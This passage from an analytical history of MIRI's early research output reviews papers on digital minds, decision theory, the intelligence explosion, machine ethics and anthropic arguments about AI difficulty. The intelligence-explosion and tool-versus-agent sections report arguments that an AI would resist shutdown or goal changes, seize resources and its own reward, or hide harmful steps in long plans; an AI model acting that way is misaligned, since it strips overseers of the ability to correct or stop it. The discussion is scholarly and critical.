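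The paper contains no such proof and no method for finding one. Its main proposal is close to what Yudkowsky had been calling Friendly AI since 2001. The paper's contribution was to connect that proposal with the literature on machine ethics and publish it in a peer-reviewed philosophy journal, as Muehlhauser had urged the institute to do in March 2011.

### Sotala on digital minds

Sotala's two articles came out in 2012 in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*. "Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds" asks what a mind running on a computer could do that a human brain cannot. An upload is a person's mind copied from the brain into software. Sotala sorts the advantages into four groups:

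- **Hardware.** A digital mind could think faster than a brain, or do more at once.
- **Self-improvement.** It could rewrite its own algorithms, add new mental abilities and change its own motivations.
- **Cooperation.** It could copy itself, pass skills directly to other minds, and work with its copies without conflicts of interest.
- **Freedom from human handicaps.** It need not share our small working memory, our biases or our habit of believing what is socially convenient.

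The article matters for the institute's case because most of these advantages don't depend on a cleverer design. Even if a digital mind were only as able as a good engineer, somebody with enough computers could make a thousand copies of it within a day, while a human engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and train. Sotala argues that how quickly this happens depends on how computer hardware is growing at the time and on how easy minds are to modify. If the first digital mind needs the biggest computer in the world, nobody will be able to run a second copy for a while.

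Sotala's list is useful, but it does not show how much each advantage matters. The writer Kevin Kelly had made the best-known objection to arguments from speed in his 2008 essay "Thinkism", which was that many problems take time to solve no matter how fast anyone thinks. A researcher trying to extend human life, for example, has to wait for cells to grow and age. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), its media director, Michael Anissimov, replied that a smarter mind could break a problem into parts and run many more experiments at once. That would help less when each experiment depends on the result of the last than when the experiments are independent.

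The other article, "Coalescing Minds", which Sotala wrote with the Finnish AI researcher Harri Valpola, is about joining minds. It starts with an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that works with it as smoothly as the brain's own parts work with each other. As a person aged, their memory and personality might gradually move into the exocortex, until the person could survive the death of the original brain. Sotala and Valpola think this may be the easiest route to uploading.

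If two people could extend their brains in this way, they could also connect the extensions. A weak connection would only improve communication, but a strong one might merge the two people into a single mind, which the article compares to a split-brain operation in reverse. In that operation, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibers between the halves of the brain, which can then act partly independently. People might also share particular memories without merging permanently, and the boundaries between persons could eventually become loose.

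The paper has little to do with keeping an AI friendly. The August 2011 plan called for associates who worked on AI, decision theory and related fields, and the paper is only loosely connected to those fields.

### Decision theory on Less Wrong

The associates' most technical work outside the AGI conferences appeared on Less Wrong, without peer review. In July 2012 MIRI (2012) listed progress in decision theory, made on the site and through the associates, among the goals it had met. In December 2011, for example, associates contributed to the post "A model of UDT with a halting oracle", which Vladimir Slepnev wrote using an idea that he and Nesov had worked out.

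UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai had proposed on Less Wrong. Roughly, an agent using it treats its decision as the output of a program and picks the output that leads to the best result everywhere that program runs. The post applies this to Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take either a closed box alone or both that box and another containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

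In the model, the agent is a program that can read its own code and the world's code. The world runs the agent's program once to predict its choice and again to find out what it chooses. The agent can also use an oracle to check whether a statement has a proof in a formal system such as ordinary arithmetic. The obvious plan is to search for proofs of "if I do *a*, I get *u* dollars" for each action *a*, and then take the action with the highest *u*.

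This plan is flawed because, in logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. If the agent could prove that it will not take the closed box alone, it could also prove that taking only that box would yield nothing, or any other amount. It might then turn down a million dollars because of this worthless proof.

Slepnev and Nesov's agent therefore first checks, for each action, whether there is a proof that it will not take that action. If there is one, it takes the action at once. If the formal system proves only true statements, no such proof can exist, because the agent would make its conclusion false by taking the action. So the agent cannot prove two different payoffs for the same action, since together they would prove that it does not take that action. In Newcomb's problem, it finds that taking only the closed box pays $1,000,000 and taking both boxes pays $1,000,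 so it takes only the closed box.

No real computer could run this agent, because the oracle answers questions that no program can answer in general. But the argument is exact and short enough for a reader to check. It also addressed the institute's open problems more directly than either of Sotala's articles did, although it did not appear in a peer-reviewed publication.

### Whether the program caused the research

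Under a heading about the institute's upgraded research output, MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) repeated Muehlhauser's comparison with all past years combined, counting papers by fellows and associates together. A donor would naturally have taken this to mean that the institute was producing more research, which is only partly true if the associates would have written the same papers anyway.

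The dates suggest that they often would have. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, April 2012* (2012) lists Sotala as a "new" associate and both journal articles as forthcoming. He was not among the associates who joined in January, so he had almost certainly written the articles before becoming one. Hibbard became an associate more than three months after the deadline for the 2012 AGI conference, where he presented two papers. Nesov had been posting on decision theory since 2009. When the Singularity Institute announced Fallenstein as an associate, it listed Fallenstein's work on logical uncertainty, the problem of reasoning about mathematical facts not yet proved, among the original research already on Less Wrong.

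The *Topoi* paper is harder to judge. Fox was an associate by the time the institute advertised its 2012 publications, but he may not have been one when he began writing it. None of the announcements of new associates names Yampolskiy, who already had a university post. A later biography, the World Economic Forum's *Roman V. Yampolskiy*, calls him a research advisor to MIRI. He could clearly have written on the subject without the institute, though perhaps not with Fox.

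The support on offer is also unlikely to have had a large effect on the journal articles. Travel money can help get a paper presented at a conference, but publishing in a journal doesn't require travel. An affiliation might have made an author without a university post look more serious to editors, though this benefit would have been small.

There is better evidence that the program led to new work when the institute brought associates together. In November 2012 it invited Christiano, Barasz and Herreshoff to Berkeley to work with Yudkowsky for a week on one mathematical problem in Friendly AI. The participants thought their result was worth one to three papers, and it led to the draft that Gowers and other mathematicians discussed in 2013. The institute chose the problem and provided the place, so it can fairly claim to have caused this research. It is less clear that the title of associate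 mattered, because Herreshoff had worked with the institute on and off since 2007 and became an associate only the month after the workshop.

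## Papers and book chapters with coauthors

The institute's paid staff also wrote papers, mostly with one coauthor. Muehlhauser wrote one with Anna Salamon and another with Louie Helm, both published in April 2013 in a book on the technological singularity. Carl Shulman and Eliezer Yudkowsky each wrote one with Nick Bostrom of Oxford. Shulman's came out in 2012 and Yudkowsky's in mid-2014. The delays to Muehlhauser's and Yudkowsky's papers made the institute's count of publications for 2012 inaccurate.

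### The Springer volume

In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Moor and colleagues wanted to find out whether the singularity was a scientific idea. They used the word to mean a radical break in human history, caused by either machines smarter than people or people who had greatly enhanced themselves. They asked economists, biologists, computer scientists, philosophers and futurists fifteen questions, including what evidence could refute the idea, and wanted answers that would turn it into "a coherent and falsifiable conjecture". Nineteen essays follow the editors' introduction, all but two with a short reply from another writer.

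People from the institute wrote or cowrote four of the nineteen chapters: Muehlhauser's two, one by Yudkowsky on Friendly AI, and one by Yampolskiy and Fox on the range of possible minds. The book's subject was very close to the institute's own, but skeptics wrote most of its last part. One essay there compares belief in the singularity to a kind of Christian faith that denies the relevance of evidence.

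The book has a 2012 Springer copyright but came out in April 2013. Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter already uses the name the institute adopted in January 2013.

### Muehlhauser and Salamon on the intelligence explosion

In December 2011, MIRI told supporters that Muehlhauser and Salamon were working on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". Muehlhauser posted parts of it on Less Wrong and revised them in response to comments. While the complete version was under peer review, he asked for more comments in the post *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, which by March 31, 2012 linked to a preprint. One reader thought the paper considerably better than the earlier drafts and among the clearest on the subject.

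Muehlhauser and Salamon argue that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and that, if it comes, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. They also argue that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit them enormously. They use "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as people in nearly every area that matters. IBM's Watson, which had beaten the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, does not qualify, because it would be helpless if dropped in a pond or asked to do original science, even with a month to prepare.

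They begin with how hard it is to predict when such a system will arrive. Experts do little better than laypeople at long-range forecasts (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala soon examined experts' record on AI in particular), and faster hardware doesn't help people who don't know what program to run on it. They also try counting the years since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field. Suppose a coin toss decides each year whether AI arrives, and nobody knows how the coin is weighted. If the chance of arrival were 90 percent a year, the probability of 56 years without AI would be 10⁻⁵⁶. At 10 percent a year it would be 0.3 percent, at 1 percent it would be 57 percent, and at one in a million it would be almost 100 percent. So the long wait is excellent evidence that AI won't arrive next year, but it barely helps us choose between an average wait of a century and one of a million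 years.

They then write that progress might slow if computer hardware stops improving, the easy discoveries run out, society collapses, or people decide not to build AI. It might speed up because of larger datasets, more scientists, the savings from replacing workers with machines, and the advantage a government or company would gain by building AI first. Better algorithms can matter as much as better hardware. In 1997, Deep Blue needed about 1.5 trillion instructions per second to play chess at the level of the world champion. Six years later, Deep Junior needed only a hundredth of that.

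They also rely on two theoretical results. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, favors the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change would help. No computer can run AIXI, but Hutter and others had built a rough approximation that learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man from scratch. These results are the weakest part of the case, because a definition of perfect decisions doesn't show how to make good ones with limited time and memory. Muehlhauser and Salamon concede in a footnote that finding usable approximations to AIXI probably won't be enough.

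They conclude that it would be a mistake to be 90 percent confident either that AI will arrive this century or that it won't. Any probability from about 10 to 90 percent fits this conclusion. They admit that the claim is "not scientific", although the editors had asked for something falsifiable. But even a 10 percent chance is enough for their purpose. Someone who declines to fund safety research is already betting that AI is not near, and 10 percent is far larger than the minute probabilities that Karnofsky had refused to act on.

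#### From human-level AI to an explosion

Their case for an explosion has two parts, one about what an AI could do and one about what it would have reason to do. The first part relies on the advantages of digital minds that Sotala had listed, such as speed and easy copying. If one AI became 10 percent better at earning money than the others, its owners could replace all the others with copies of it.

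The second part comes from Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued that almost any final goal gives an AI the same intermediate goals. An AI with the goal of proving theorems will prove fewer of them if someone switches it off or gives it another goal, so it has reason to prevent both. It will prove more if it becomes more intelligent and gets more computers, so it has reason to seek those too. Once people have built an AI that designs AI better than they do, its interest in becoming more intelligent could start the loop that Good had described.

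The loop could be slow at first and then speed up abruptly. In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Salamon borrow an explanation from the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose that people need 100 days to design a better AI, and that an existing AI can do some of the tasks almost instantly. When it can do 50 percent of the work, people still need 50 days, and raising its share to 51 percent saves only one day. When it can do 98 percent, people need two days, so raising its share to 99 percent doubles the speed of the whole project, and at 100 percent there is no human work left to wait for.

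They leave open how fast the explosion would be and whether it would produce one dominant AI or several. This is a large gap, because the danger depends on the answers. People would have a much better chance of correcting a mistake if the explosion took twenty years than if it took a weekend.

#### What they recommend

Intelligence helps with any goal, so an AI far more intelligent than people would be no more likely to share their values. It would also have reason to acquire resources whatever its goal, so Muehlhauser and Salamon expect human extinction by default. They doubt that people could keep such a machine locked up or make it shut down when it misbehaves, because they would have to outsmart something more intelligent than themselves. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed a "Nanny AI" that would hold back an intelligence explosion until people knew what they wanted from it.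 Muehlhauser and Salamon suspect that building a safe nanny would be about as hard as building a Friendly AI.

Muehlhauser and Salamon recommend "differential intellectual progress", which means making sure that work on AI safety advances faster than work on AI's abilities. Bostrom had already proposed speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. They extend this to ideas, because they think a good outcome also depends on solving problems in decision theory and the theory of value before anyone builds the first AI. Those were the institute's own research topics. They don't suggest how anyone would slow the work on AI's abilities, which thousands of people were doing in companies and universities.

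### Hanson's reply

Hanson wrote the reply printed after the chapter. He doesn't dispute that AI may come or that it may be powerful, but he thinks these details hardly matter because the same worry arises whenever change speeds up. Each generation has more power than the last and somewhat different values, and the faster these changes happen, the more of them people live to see and dislike. To make the point, Hanson quotes the chapter's warning about machines, replacing Muehlhauser and Salamon's references to AI with "descendants".

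Hanson calls their solution "value totalitarianism", by analogy with governments that sacrifice economic growth to keep political control. As he sees it, they want the world to delay more capable descendants until someone can permanently set those descendants' values. This would work only if the first efficient AIs had a transparent design, with a place to write in the values. Either all the teams building AI would also have to agree on good values, or the first team to succeed would have to choose good values and then stop everyone else. Hanson doubts that this is feasible and fears the concentration of power it would require, but he grants that it belongs among the options.

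Hanson's point about power is strong, and the chapter supports it. Muehlhauser and Salamon write that a Friendly AI with enough of a lead "could permanently prevent the creation of unsafe AIs". His comparison with generations is less convincing, because parents who dislike their children's values can usually still live out their lives alongside them. Muehlhauser and Salamon had seen Hanson make a similar argument before, and they answer in a footnote that conflict with AIs could end the human species.

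### Karnofsky on tools and agents

When Karnofsky asked for the best current explanation of the institute's basic position, people sent him to this chapter. He objected instead that it assumed an advanced AI would be an agent, which acts in the world to achieve a goal, whereas he thought it could just as well be a tool.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each one for distance and traffic, and displays the best. A user who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky said that tools and agents both first calculate which action would do most to raise some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the action, its probable results, and the alternatives. He thought nearly all existing software worked as a tool or could easily be set up to do so, and he expected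 the same of advanced AI. Such a tool might help people work out how to build a safe agent, which would make the institute's earlier theory unnecessary.

The chapter's central argument, that an AI would protect itself and gather resources, assumes that the AI has a final goal, and a route planner has no such goal to protect. Muehlhauser and Salamon build this assumption into their definition of intelligence as an agent's capacity to shape the world "according to the agent's preferences". The closest they come to discussing a tool is a couple of sentences on an "Oracle AI", a machine that only answers questions. They say that it has its own dangers and refer readers to other papers. Karnofsky had looked at one of these, by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, and found that it also assumed an agent, though one confined to a box.

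He had heard several answers from the institute's supporters and was not satisfied with them:

- Some said that an AI would have to improve itself and would become an agent in the process. He replied that the process could stop after a set number of rounds and deliver a better tool.
- Some said that it would have to go out and collect data. He replied that it could work with the data it had and report that more would be useful.
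- Some said that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's theory, so the world would need security measures against such people instead.

In his reply that summer, Yudkowsky argued that a tool and an agent would be much more alike on the inside than on the outside. Both would need a model of the world that makes good predictions, and a tool that reports to its user would first have to find the user in that model. Either project would therefore need people who can look at a piece of mathematics and see what it would do in reality. Such a person could see from the equations for AIXI that it would try to seize control of its own reward, and that it might drop an anvil on its own head because the equations represent it as separate from the world. Yudkowsky wrote that supposing these experts are useful only for agents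 is like supposing that someone who improves sales for an orange company could not do it for a banana company. He also thought that tools had enough hidden problems of their own that they would not be much safer than agents.

Muehlhauser had read Karnofsky's post before it was published. He told Karnofsky that his objections were either correct or mistaken, and that the institute had never clearly answered the mistaken ones in writing. He counted the objection about tools among the mistaken ones. In his long reply in July, he relied on Yudkowsky's two points. Karnofsky had also put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even for an AI that a hundred experts had checked and found Friendly. Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and added some reasons of his own, but he thought that not trying would be worse.

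Yudkowsky's reply defends the institute's research better than it defends the chapter. A tool could do harm without any intention to deceive. You can check a driving route by looking at it, but nobody could check a plan with a hundred thousand steps, and a short summary might leave out the step that kills people. This gives tool builders a reason to want safety experts, but it doesn't restore the argument that an AI would resist being switched off, which applies only to agents. The chapter's own point about the rewards for whoever builds AI first would have been a better defense. If a tool needs only a different second step to become an agent, somebody will be tempted to write that step. Karnofsky's answer about security would then matter a great deal, but the institute would at least have had a reason to study agents.

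The book came out about a year after the preprint, but the printed chapter still has only the brief remark about oracles. A reader who shared Karnofsky's doubt would have had to find the answer on Less Wrong.

### Muehlhauser and Helm on machine ethics

If an AI turns out to be an agent, somebody has to choose its goals. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explain why this is harder than it sounds in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. Springer printed the chapter under its earlier title, "The Singularity and Machine Ethics". The printed version cites web pages accessed in late March 2012, so Muehlhauser and Helm were probably finishing it at about the same time as the other chapter. The institute's version has minor changes and includes a reference from August 2012.

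Muehlhauser and Helm avoid the word "intelligence" because people associate it with good qualities such as honesty. They use the term "machine superoptimizer" instead, for a machine that is very good at achieving its goals in many environments. If its goal were to make paperclips, it would make a great many and would not stop at any number.

To show what this means for ethics, they imagine a genie that will return in fifty years and ask you for a set of moral principles, which it will then enforce everywhere, forever and to the letter. They call it the Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly as its master tells it. Because the genie has unlimited power and no common sense, it would carry out even the repugnant consequences of those principles, and philosophers have found such consequences in every moral theory proposed so far.

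#### Pleasure as a goal

Muehlhauser and Helm's fullest example is hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that we should bring about as much pleasure as possible. A programmer who wanted a machine to follow it would first have to define pleasure. According to the neuroscience they cite, pleasure is more like a gloss that certain small brain regions add to a sensation than a sensation itself, so the same taste can be pleasant or not depending on whether those regions are active.

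Suppose the programmer uses this definition and tells the machine to maximize the gloss in human brains. The machine could operate on people so that a single experience gave them the greatest possible pleasure, and then supply that experience all day. That experience could be lying still on the ground, which is easy to arrange. This would score higher than giving everybody an interesting life, which would be slow, take many resources, and still include dull periods.

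The programmer might object that this definition was too narrow and count any reward signal, whether in a brain or a computer. But then the machine would not need people. It could fill the space around it with tiny programs, each with its reward signal set to the highest number it could hold, roughly as Muehlhauser had described in his September 2011 interview.

Most people find both results horrible, although each contains far more pleasure, as the programmer defines it, than the world does now. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that we value other things besides pleasure. The chapter improves on the interview by showing that a more careful definition of pleasure doesn't help.

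Other simple goals would also go wrong. A machine that had to minimize human suffering could painlessly kill everyone. If it had to satisfy human desires, it would face conflicts both within a person and between people, and changing the desires might be easier than fulfilling them. Added rules would not restrain the machine, for the reason Muehlhauser had given in the interview. Letting it learn ethics from examples has a different problem, which the paper illustrates with a story from Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. The army trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees, and it seemed to do very well. Then somebody noticed that the network had learned to recognize shadows, because all the pictures with tanks came from a sunny day and all the others from a cloudy one.

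Muehlhauser and Helm can't prove that every moral theory fails. They name thirteen others that they had no space for, including Kant's, and invite readers to test these on the machine themselves. The argument also depends heavily on the genie taking its instructions literally. Karnofsky had noticed that in practice programmers judge software's intelligence by whether its answers are useful to people, so a successful AI might acquire a sense of what people want along the way. Muehlhauser and Helm have a partial answer, which is that a machine could understand what its programmers meant and still have the goal they wrote. But this again assumes that someone writes a precise goal into the machine, which is how the institute expected people to build AI.

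#### What to give the machine instead

We can't simply tell the machine what we value, because we don't know. In one experiment, researchers showed men pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give some of the men the photograph they had rejected. Few noticed, and the rest readily explained a choice they hadn't made. One said he liked the woman's smile, though the woman he had originally picked looked solemn.

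Muehlhauser and Helm suggest giving the machine the values people would have if they knew more, much as Yudkowsky had in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". As Muehlhauser had recommended in March 2011, they present Yudkowsky's proposal as one of the philosophers' idealized preference theories. They single out its phrase "grown up farther together" as especially vulnerable.

They also give an example of how researchers might begin. The brain seems to have at least two systems for valuing things. One repeats whatever worked before, and the other compares the expected results of different actions. Someone who has given up sugar but still reaches for the biscuits is acting on the habitual system. If the deliberate system turned out to be consistent, scientists might be able to read a person's real preferences from it and treat the habit as interference. This is a more definite research proposal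 than anything in the other chapter. They list the hardest questions it would still leave open: whose values to use, how to extrapolate them, and whether different people's values would ever converge.

The philosopher Jordi Vallverdú, who wrote the printed reply, wouldn't accept "a single concept, line or idea" in the chapter about ethics. He thinks ethics is a product of culture and there are no true values to discover. He also thinks feelings and values depend on having a particular kind of body, so machines with different bodies would have their own ethics. Neither objection weakens the chapter much, because Muehlhauser and Helm set aside whether moral truths exist and want the machine to work from human values wherever those come from. They would agree that a machine won't have human values unless somebody puts them there. Vallverdú's point that different communities may never agree is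 stronger, because extrapolated values are little use as a single goal if they don't converge.

### Shulman and Bostrom on the evidence from evolution

Muehlhauser and Salamon mention in passing that we might learn from evolution how hard it is to create intelligence, but that there is a complication. Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) is about that complication. They were working on the paper in December 2011, and it appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published a well-known paper on the singularity by the philosopher David Chalmers in 2010.

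Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec, among others, had argued roughly that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so engineers, who understand things and can plan ahead, should be able to produce intelligence too, perhaps before long.

But we were bound to find that evolution had produced intelligent life on our planet. Whether intelligent life evolves on one habitable planet in ten or one in a billion billion, everyone who wonders about the question will live on a planet where it evolved, as long as the universe is large enough for this to happen somewhere. Both theories predict with certainty that we would find ourselves on such a planet, so this observation gives us no reason to prefer either. And if evolution needed a billion billion planets to produce intelligence once, its success doesn't show that engineers will find it easy to do the same.

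Shulman and Bostrom then argue that how much of the argument survives depends on how you should reason about your own existence. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the fact that you exist favors theories on which there are more observers. In the example, intelligent life would be a hundred million billion times more common if it evolved on one planet in ten, so the assumption strongly favors that theory. This restores the argument from evolution and makes it stronger than before. But the assumption has a serious drawback. If you give even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like you, the assumption requires you to be certain that there are.

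The main alternative is the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which you should reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist. This assumption doesn't favor universes with more observers, so judging how hard intelligence is to evolve requires other evidence. Some of it comes from animals. The selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors became intelligent, but not that octopuses or crows would, since their ancestors split from ours long ago. In slides on the same argument, Shulman points out that octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly clever after starting from something like a flatworm. He sees three possible explanations. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. The animals' level may be easy to reach, but with an extremely unlikely step between it and ours. Or the flatworm's nervous system may have been a lucky accident that was easy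 to extend, and all these animals inherited it.

Timing helps to choose among these explanations, through an argument that goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter. A step in evolution is hard if it would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. Such a step never happens on most planets, and where it does happen, it is about equally likely to happen at any time in the habitable period. So if there are *n* hard steps in a habitable period of length *T*, the average gap between them is *T*/(*n* + 1), no matter how hard each one is. With five hard steps in five billion years, the gaps would average more than 800 million years. Apes about as clever as chimpanzees have probably existed for less than a fortieth of that time, which makes it unlikely that the change from their intelligence to ours was a hard step, though earlier steps, such as the evolution of flatworms, could still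 have been hard.

Even if evolution found intelligence easily, engineers would have to find shortcuts rather than copy its method. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that computers would need more than a century of progress at the pace of Moore's law to match the computation that evolution used, according to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, a later post on the Alignment Forum.

Of the four papers, this one probably did most to show outsiders that the institute could do serious research. It examines an argument that favored its own side, identifies a flaw that supporters had overlooked, and works out how much of the argument still holds. A reader can follow each step without first accepting that AI is dangerous.

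### Bostrom and Yudkowsky on the ethics of AI

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's 2011 draft, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, is a survey written for *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*. MIRI announced the finished book on June 19, 2014, in *New chapter in Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*.

The chapter starts with problems that ordinary software could cause soon. A bank might use a program to judge mortgage applications and find that it rejects black applicants more often, even though it has no data on race. If the program is a complicated neural network, the bank may not be able to find out why. The next section covers the safety of machines that approach human intelligence and work in areas their designers never considered. Bostrom and Yudkowsky then ask when a machine would deserve moral consideration. They argue that if two beings have the same abilities and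 the same conscious experience, it makes no moral difference that one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. Another section discusses how artificial minds might differ from ours, for instance by living through more subjective time in an hour. The chapter ends with superintelligence and how to make sure it does good.

A Less Wrong reader who had seen the draft found little new in it. The same is true of most handbook chapters, which exist to introduce students to a subject. This helped the institute, because after several pages on mortgages and moral status, students who had never heard of Friendly AI would read about it in a standard reference work.

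### What Bostrom contributed

Bostrom's contribution is easiest to see in the paper with Shulman, which uses principles he had named and analyzed in *Anthropic Bias* (2002), his book on observation selection effects. Shulman's slides show that he could present the argument clearly on his own, so he was more than a junior partner. But without Bostrom's earlier work, they would have had to build much of the theory themselves.

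It is harder to tell who wrote which parts of the Cambridge chapter. Another Less Wrong reader guessed that Bostrom wrote the sections on moral status and unusual minds and that Yudkowsky wrote the rest. The guess is plausible, because Yudkowsky had been writing about the safety of advanced AI for a decade.

Bostrom also brought an Oxford affiliation, which seems to have helped the institute publish for a wider audience. The two pieces he cowrote with its staff appeared in an established philosophy journal and a general handbook of AI, while the two chapters the staff wrote without him appeared in a book for readers already interested in the singularity.

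## Papers commissioned from outside researchers

The unpaid associates could not clear the backlog of 30 to 40 papers that Muehlhauser had described in December 2011, because several had jobs or studies elsewhere. So in 2012 he hired remote researchers by the hour to do most of the work on papers he directed, and gave one established philosopher a grant to write a paper for a leading journal.

In the 2012 post *Is community-collaborative article production possible?*, Muehlhauser explained that papers mainly required staff time. An article like the one he had written with Salamon could take 150 to 800 hours, and the whole backlog would take between 4,500 and 32,000. Muehlhauser worked about 60 hours a week, so writing it all himself would have taken between a year and a half and ten years, even if he did nothing else.

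Muehlhauser worked out a remedy with Louie Helm and Nick Beckstead. A staff member would choose a paper and write an abstract, with notes on what the paper should contain. A remote researcher would then search the literature and summarize it, and a contest on Less Wrong would bring in further help. By May 2012 Muehlhauser was directing each paper and planning to write the final draft himself, with remote researchers doing most of the work in between. He expected to put in 5 to 20 percent of the hours, which meant 8 to 30 hours for a short paper and 40 to 160 for a long one.

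### Hiring by the hour

The institute advertised on Less Wrong for remote researchers. The job was at least 20 hours a week and paid $14 an hour to start, with raises for good work. Age and credentials didn't matter, but applicants had to be able to search the literature, judge studies critically and summarize what they found. The institute described the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, known for long reviews of the research on subjects such as sunk costs, as close to ideal, but said most of the work required less skill than his.

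As a test, applicants reviewed the research on how people change their habits. Muehlhauser later thought this test took so long that it had screened out capable people, so he advertised again with a shorter one. The researchers reported their own hours, but they worked in shared documents, so a supervisor would notice if somebody claimed two hours and had changed nothing. Another advertisement, *The Singularity Institute is hiring remote editors*, offered the same starting pay to people who could polish second drafts. According to MIRI, the institute had about a dozen remote researchers by July 2012. It was still taking applications in December.

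Some of this work was not for papers on AI. In the test question, the institute asked applicants what the research on habits meant for its rationality training, and it listed psychology first among the subjects in the advertisement. It told applicants that it was about to act on their results, so their work would not disappear into a "journal abyss".

The $14 hourly rate was also only slightly below Muehlhauser's own. He told Less Wrong readers that he earned $48,000 a year, which is a little over $15 an hour at 60 hours a week. A remote researcher who took a fifth longer than he would have needed therefore cost the institute more. The arrangement made sense only if his time was worth much more to the institute than his salary, as he believed it was. He also had to run the organization, which remote researchers could not do for him.

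### The dozen papers

Some of the dozen papers that Muehlhauser had in development that May are hard to trace. The Computer History Museum's biography from the time, *Luke Muehlhauser*, mentions two, a review of proposals for dealing with superhuman AI and a paper on the field's recent advances. The first very likely became "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk", which Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy released through the institute in 2013 and then published in the journal *Physica Scripta*. The second seems not to have appeared. Muehlhauser's article with Bostrom, which he had expected *Communications of the ACM* to find too philosophical, was probably "Why We Need Friendly AI". It came out in 2014 in *Think*, a philosophy journal for general readers.

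The institute's list of peer-reviewed publications for 2012 includes no paper by Muehlhauser, so the new way of working had not produced one with his name on it by the end of that year. His two chapters for Springer had slipped to 2013, and he had drafted both before he described the arrangement. He had often pointed out that some delay was normal, but the finished papers that can be traced also depended on coauthors who could have written them without much help.

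Muehlhauser also planned a larger project. According to the *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”*, Yudkowsky would first explain the open problems in a series of posts on Less Wrong, and Muehlhauser would then organize a team to present them in academic form. He estimated that this would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own, and $40,000 for staff, remote researchers and perhaps some academic consultants. In July 2012 MIRI announced that Yudkowsky was planning the posts. The closest equivalent to the academic document was a technical research agenda that Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote in 2014. By then both worked for the institute on such problems, so the agenda was not really outsourced.

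The institute also hoped to outsource Yudkowsky's rationality books. From late 2012, it paid a professional author with at least one best-selling science book a retainer to work on them. In 2015 it instead published an edited collection of Yudkowsky's original blog posts.

Muehlhauser knew the approach had limits. He told a reader that people who could write introductory and explanatory papers cost less to hire than people who could solve problems in decision theory. He went to a professional for a paper on decision theory.

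### A grant for a philosopher

Around June 2012 the institute gave $20,000 to Rachael Briggs, a philosopher then working in Australia, for an introductory paper on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. The institute had published Yudkowsky's own account in 2010, but it was long and no journal had reviewed it. One reader of Muehlhauser's December 2011 answers called Yudkowsky's account a step in the right direction and thought submitting it to a journal would make it more rigorous.

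Muehlhauser described the grant as a model for others. The institute would decide on a paper it wanted, approach a few academics well suited to write it, and comment on their outlines and drafts. The grant required Briggs to publish the paper in one of ten journals, including *The Philosophical Review* and *Noûs*, which are among the most selective in philosophy. This was a much stricter standard than the institute set for its own staff. Briggs's record justified it, as *The Philosopher's Annual* had picked two of Briggs's papers as among the ten best of their year.

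### Newcomb's problem and timeless decision theory

Newcomb's problem, which Slepnev and Nesov's program also had to solve, shows why someone would want a new decision theory. Suppose a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expected you to take nothing else. You can take just that box, or you can also take a second box that holds $1,000.

People who take only the closed box find the million 99 times out of 100, so they average $990,000. People who take both boxes get $1,000 in 99 cases and $1,001,000 in the remaining case, for an average of $11,000. Taking one box has the higher average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

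Yet someone who follows causal decision theory, which many philosophers accept, takes both boxes. On this theory, you should compare only what your options would *cause*. The predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and you can't change that. Whether or not the million is there, you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking only the closed one.

The main rival is evidential decision theory, on which you should also consider what your choice would be a sign of. Taking only the closed box is a very good sign that it contains the million, so you take only that box. But this reasoning seems to lead to bad choices in other cases. For example, a gene might make people like chewing gum and also make them likely to die of a throat infection, while the gum itself gives a little protection. Chewing gum would be a sign that you have the gene, so you might decide not to.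 But that wouldn't change whether you have the gene, and you would lose the protection.

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) wanted a theory that gives the attractive answer in both cases. He extended causal decision theory by treating a decision as the result of a calculation. Two calculators will show the same answer to 7 × 8, even though neither affects the other, because they are doing the same calculation. Similarly, a predictor might be reliable because it has already done the calculation you are about to do. Its prediction and your action then both depend on the result of that calculation.

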